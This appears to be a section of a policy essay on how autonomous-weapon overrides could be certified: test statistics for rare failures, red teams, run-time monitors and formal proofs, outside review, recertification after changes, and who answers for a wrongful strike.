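Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%.

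| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | About 47 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

By the same formula, testing against the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log them. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this point about critical software in the early 1990s, and this is why aviation regulators examine how developers build the software as well as how it performs.

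An override to withhold fire needs much less evidence. Suppose testers try the hypothetical detector, which catches 90% of protected targets and raises a false alarm for 2% of lawful ones, on 100 objects of each kind and get the expected 10 misses and two false alarms. At 95% confidence for each, the true miss rate could be as high as about 16% and the false alarm rate about 6%. At those rates, over 10,000 strikes the override would still prevent about 835 units of harm and cause about 615. Two hundred trials could therefore justify the override, provided no enemy was trying to fool the detector.

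An override that fires despite an order to hold is harder to certify. Suppose a ship's gun tracks 10,000 airliners for every real missile that its commander wrongly orders it to leave alone. If the harm of missing the missile is 50 and the harm of shooting down an airliner is 1,000, the override does more harm than good once it fires on more than one airliner in 200,000. Showing a rate that low takes about 600,000 trials without a wrongful firing. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also require a very low error rate and many trials, because mistaken holds are rare and the gun has many chances to be wrong.

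The trials also have to be independent. If 30,000 test images come from 300 flights, and all the images from one flight succeed or fail together, the testers have only 300 independent trials and can rule out only a failure rate above 1%. Simulation can supply any number of trials, but a low failure rate in a simulator is weak evidence of a low failure rate in battlefield conditions that its designers did not imagine.

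### Why an enemy breaks the arithmetic

The formula treats each use of the weapon as a random draw from the conditions in the tests, but an enemy can choose the conditions. If one pattern of paint in a million makes the software falsely detect a red cross, 30,000 random trials will probably miss it, but an enemy who finds it can paint it on every barracks.

Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers usually check this with a *red team*, people who try to make the system fail. When the team succeeds, it reveals a fault that engineers can fix. An unsuccessful attempt is harder to interpret, because it shows that these people did not find a weakness with the time and access they had, and no formula converts that into a failure rate.

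The certifier could still record the effort honestly. The certificate might state that six specialists with full access to the software spent three months attacking it, and list what they tried. The certifier could then assume that the enemy will eventually do better, and ask how much harm a successful deception would cause and whether anyone would notice it.

### What monitors and proofs can add

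A *run-time monitor* is a small, separate program that checks a complicated one as it runs and intervenes if it breaks a limit. The software that pulls fighter jets away from the ground is an example. Monitors appear to greatly reduce the testing needed. If recognition software errs less than once in 100 trials, and an independent monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of those errors, both fail together less than once in 10,000 trials. Supporting those figures would take about 300 trials of each without a failure, instead of 30,000 trials of the pair.

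Independence is again hard to show, here between the monitor's failures and the main software's. Testers have to check the monitor on cases where the main software has failed. If the main software errs once in 100 trials, collecting 300 such cases takes about 30,000 trials. Testers can cause errors deliberately, but those may not resemble the errors that occur in combat.

Monitors are more convincing when they check simpler facts. On the hypothetical munition, a monitor could confirm, without having to recognise a hospital, that the landing field was still within reach, that the time window was open, and that both officers' codes were valid.

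A *formal proof* covers every possible input instead of a sample. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then use software to check a mathematical proof that it always does so. seL4, an operating system core that keeps the other programs on a computer apart, has such a proof. In tests for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers rebuilt the software of an uncrewed helicopter around seL4. Hackers who started with control of one non-critical part could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft.

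A proof holds against deliberate attack as well as chance failure, and no number of random trials can give that assurance. For the munition, engineers could prove that no message can send it to a building that planners did not approve, or that a stolen recall key can never order an attack. They could also prove that it diverts whenever its score passes the threshold, but not that the threshold is sensible or that a red cross on a roof marks a hospital. The certifier would still have to check the written specification and the assumptions about sensors and hardware on which the proof depends.

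### Certification as a form of human control

Most governments and campaigners ask for meaningful human control at the time of an attack. Under a different proposal, *meaningful human certification*, people would make the decisive judgment earlier. They would examine a weapon's behaviour, accept it for defined uses and be accountable for accepting it.

This argument is fairly persuasive for an override that withholds fire, because the commander's own judgment remains in place and certification adds a check. It is much weaker for an override that fires, because that sets aside the commander's latest judgment. For certification to be a real check, the certifier would need access to the software and all the test results, including failures, the power to refuse, and a career that did not depend on fielding the weapon by a deadline.

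Some would go further and give the job to an outside body. Governments would have two objections to that:

- **Secrecy.** An inspector who knows exactly what makes a weapon turn away could sell or leak the knowledge, and an enemy could use it within days.
- **Sovereignty.** Governments rarely let foreigners decide which weapons they may use.

Secrecy is partly a technical problem. In a 2013 paper on verifying a ban, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, suggested that states keep sealed records of each attack and lodge a *hash* of every record with an international body. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The state would reveal nothing at the time, but if someone later questioned an attack, it could open the record and prove that nobody had altered it. A state could do the same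 with an override's test results. The hash would show that the state had not rewritten the results after an accident, but not that the tests were good.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is another precedent. Its managed-access rules allow a state to cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns by other means. But certifying an override would reveal more than a chemical inspection does, because the certifier would have to judge how well a legal weapon works rather than look for banned substances.

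National sovereignty is a harder obstacle to international certification. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that American and Russian diplomats at the UN talks in September 2026 removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and references to explainability and traceability disappeared as well. An international certifier would have needed standards like those to test against. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quoted a Human Rights Watch official who described the American team as "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy".

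Allies are more plausible outside reviewers, because they already share secrets and have troops the weapon might hit. A country that hosts American forces could ask to see the test results before it accepts a weapon on its territory. In his letter, Gallego asks whether the Pentagon has briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. An allied review would let people who did not build the weapon examine the evidence, though it would not reassure an enemy's civilians.

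### When a certificate should lapse

The American directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. It does not list changes to sensors or rules of engagement, though either could make an override fail.

| Change | How it could undermine the override | What to repeat |
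|---|---|---|
| New recognition model | Errors appear on images that the old model handled correctly | All recognition trials and red-team attacks |
| New sensor | The same score no longer means the same probability | Recognition trials and the setting of the threshold |
| New rules of engagement | The rule blocks attacks that commanders now allow, or permits ones they now forbid | Legal review and choice of error costs |
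| New theatre | Protected sites are more or less common, or carry different markings | Threshold, local trials and lists of protected sites |
| A known deception | The enemy can trigger or block the rule at will | Red-team attacks, with the rule suspended if it can cause a weapon to fire |

Strict recertification conflicts with fast updates. Under the directive, engineers should be able to reprogram weapons rapidly, and each change should be tested for damage to critical safety features. If a supplier delivered a new model every month and each one needed 30,000 fresh trials, testers would have to run about 1,000 a day. One solution is to keep the override separate from the targeting software, so that engineers can update the targeting software often and the override rarely. The certifier would then need proof that an update to one cannot affect the other.

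Poor results in service should also be grounds for suspending a certificate. If the certified false alarm rate is 2%, 100 lawful strikes will produce two mistaken stops on average. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so it would be reasonable to investigate after the sixth. Overrides to fire need a stricter rule, under which a single wrongful shot suspends the power everywhere. Both rules depend on someone finding out which stops and shots were mistaken, so it is sensible to give certificates a fixed expiry date in case nobody does.

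### Who answers for a wrong override

In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of military AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Holding the operator responsible works for a weapon that follows orders, but it makes little sense for a gun that fires after its operator has said "hold", because the operator did everything possible to prevent the shot. Responsibility would then have to lie with whoever accepted the override rule and with the commander who chose to switch on a weapon that carried it.

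A certificate can make the division of responsibility clearer by stating the limits within which the override is fit for use. The certifier would answer for approving the override on inadequate evidence, and the commander for using it outside those limits. Officers who reversed a correct refusal would answer for the strike that followed. A supplier would answer for faults it knew about and hid. The state would remain responsible under international law for what its armed forces did, whoever was at fault.

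Holding individuals to account would still be difficult. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an official who misread a test report has neither. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged only one person, a Boeing pilot accused of misleading regulators about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Government approval can also protect the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot killed in a helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. A detailed override certificate could give the supplier of a faulty rule the same defence, leaving the government official who certified the rule with the most to explain.

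Fear of personal blame could also distort the certifier's judgment. People would remember an official who approved an override that let a missile through, but few would hear of one who rejected an override that would have saved a hospital. Certifiers who feared only the first error would reject every override, including good ones. It would be fairer to judge them on whether they asked for the right evidence and stated the expected error rates truthfully. They would then be blamed for concealing a failed test, but not for mistaken stops that occurred at the certified rate of 2%.
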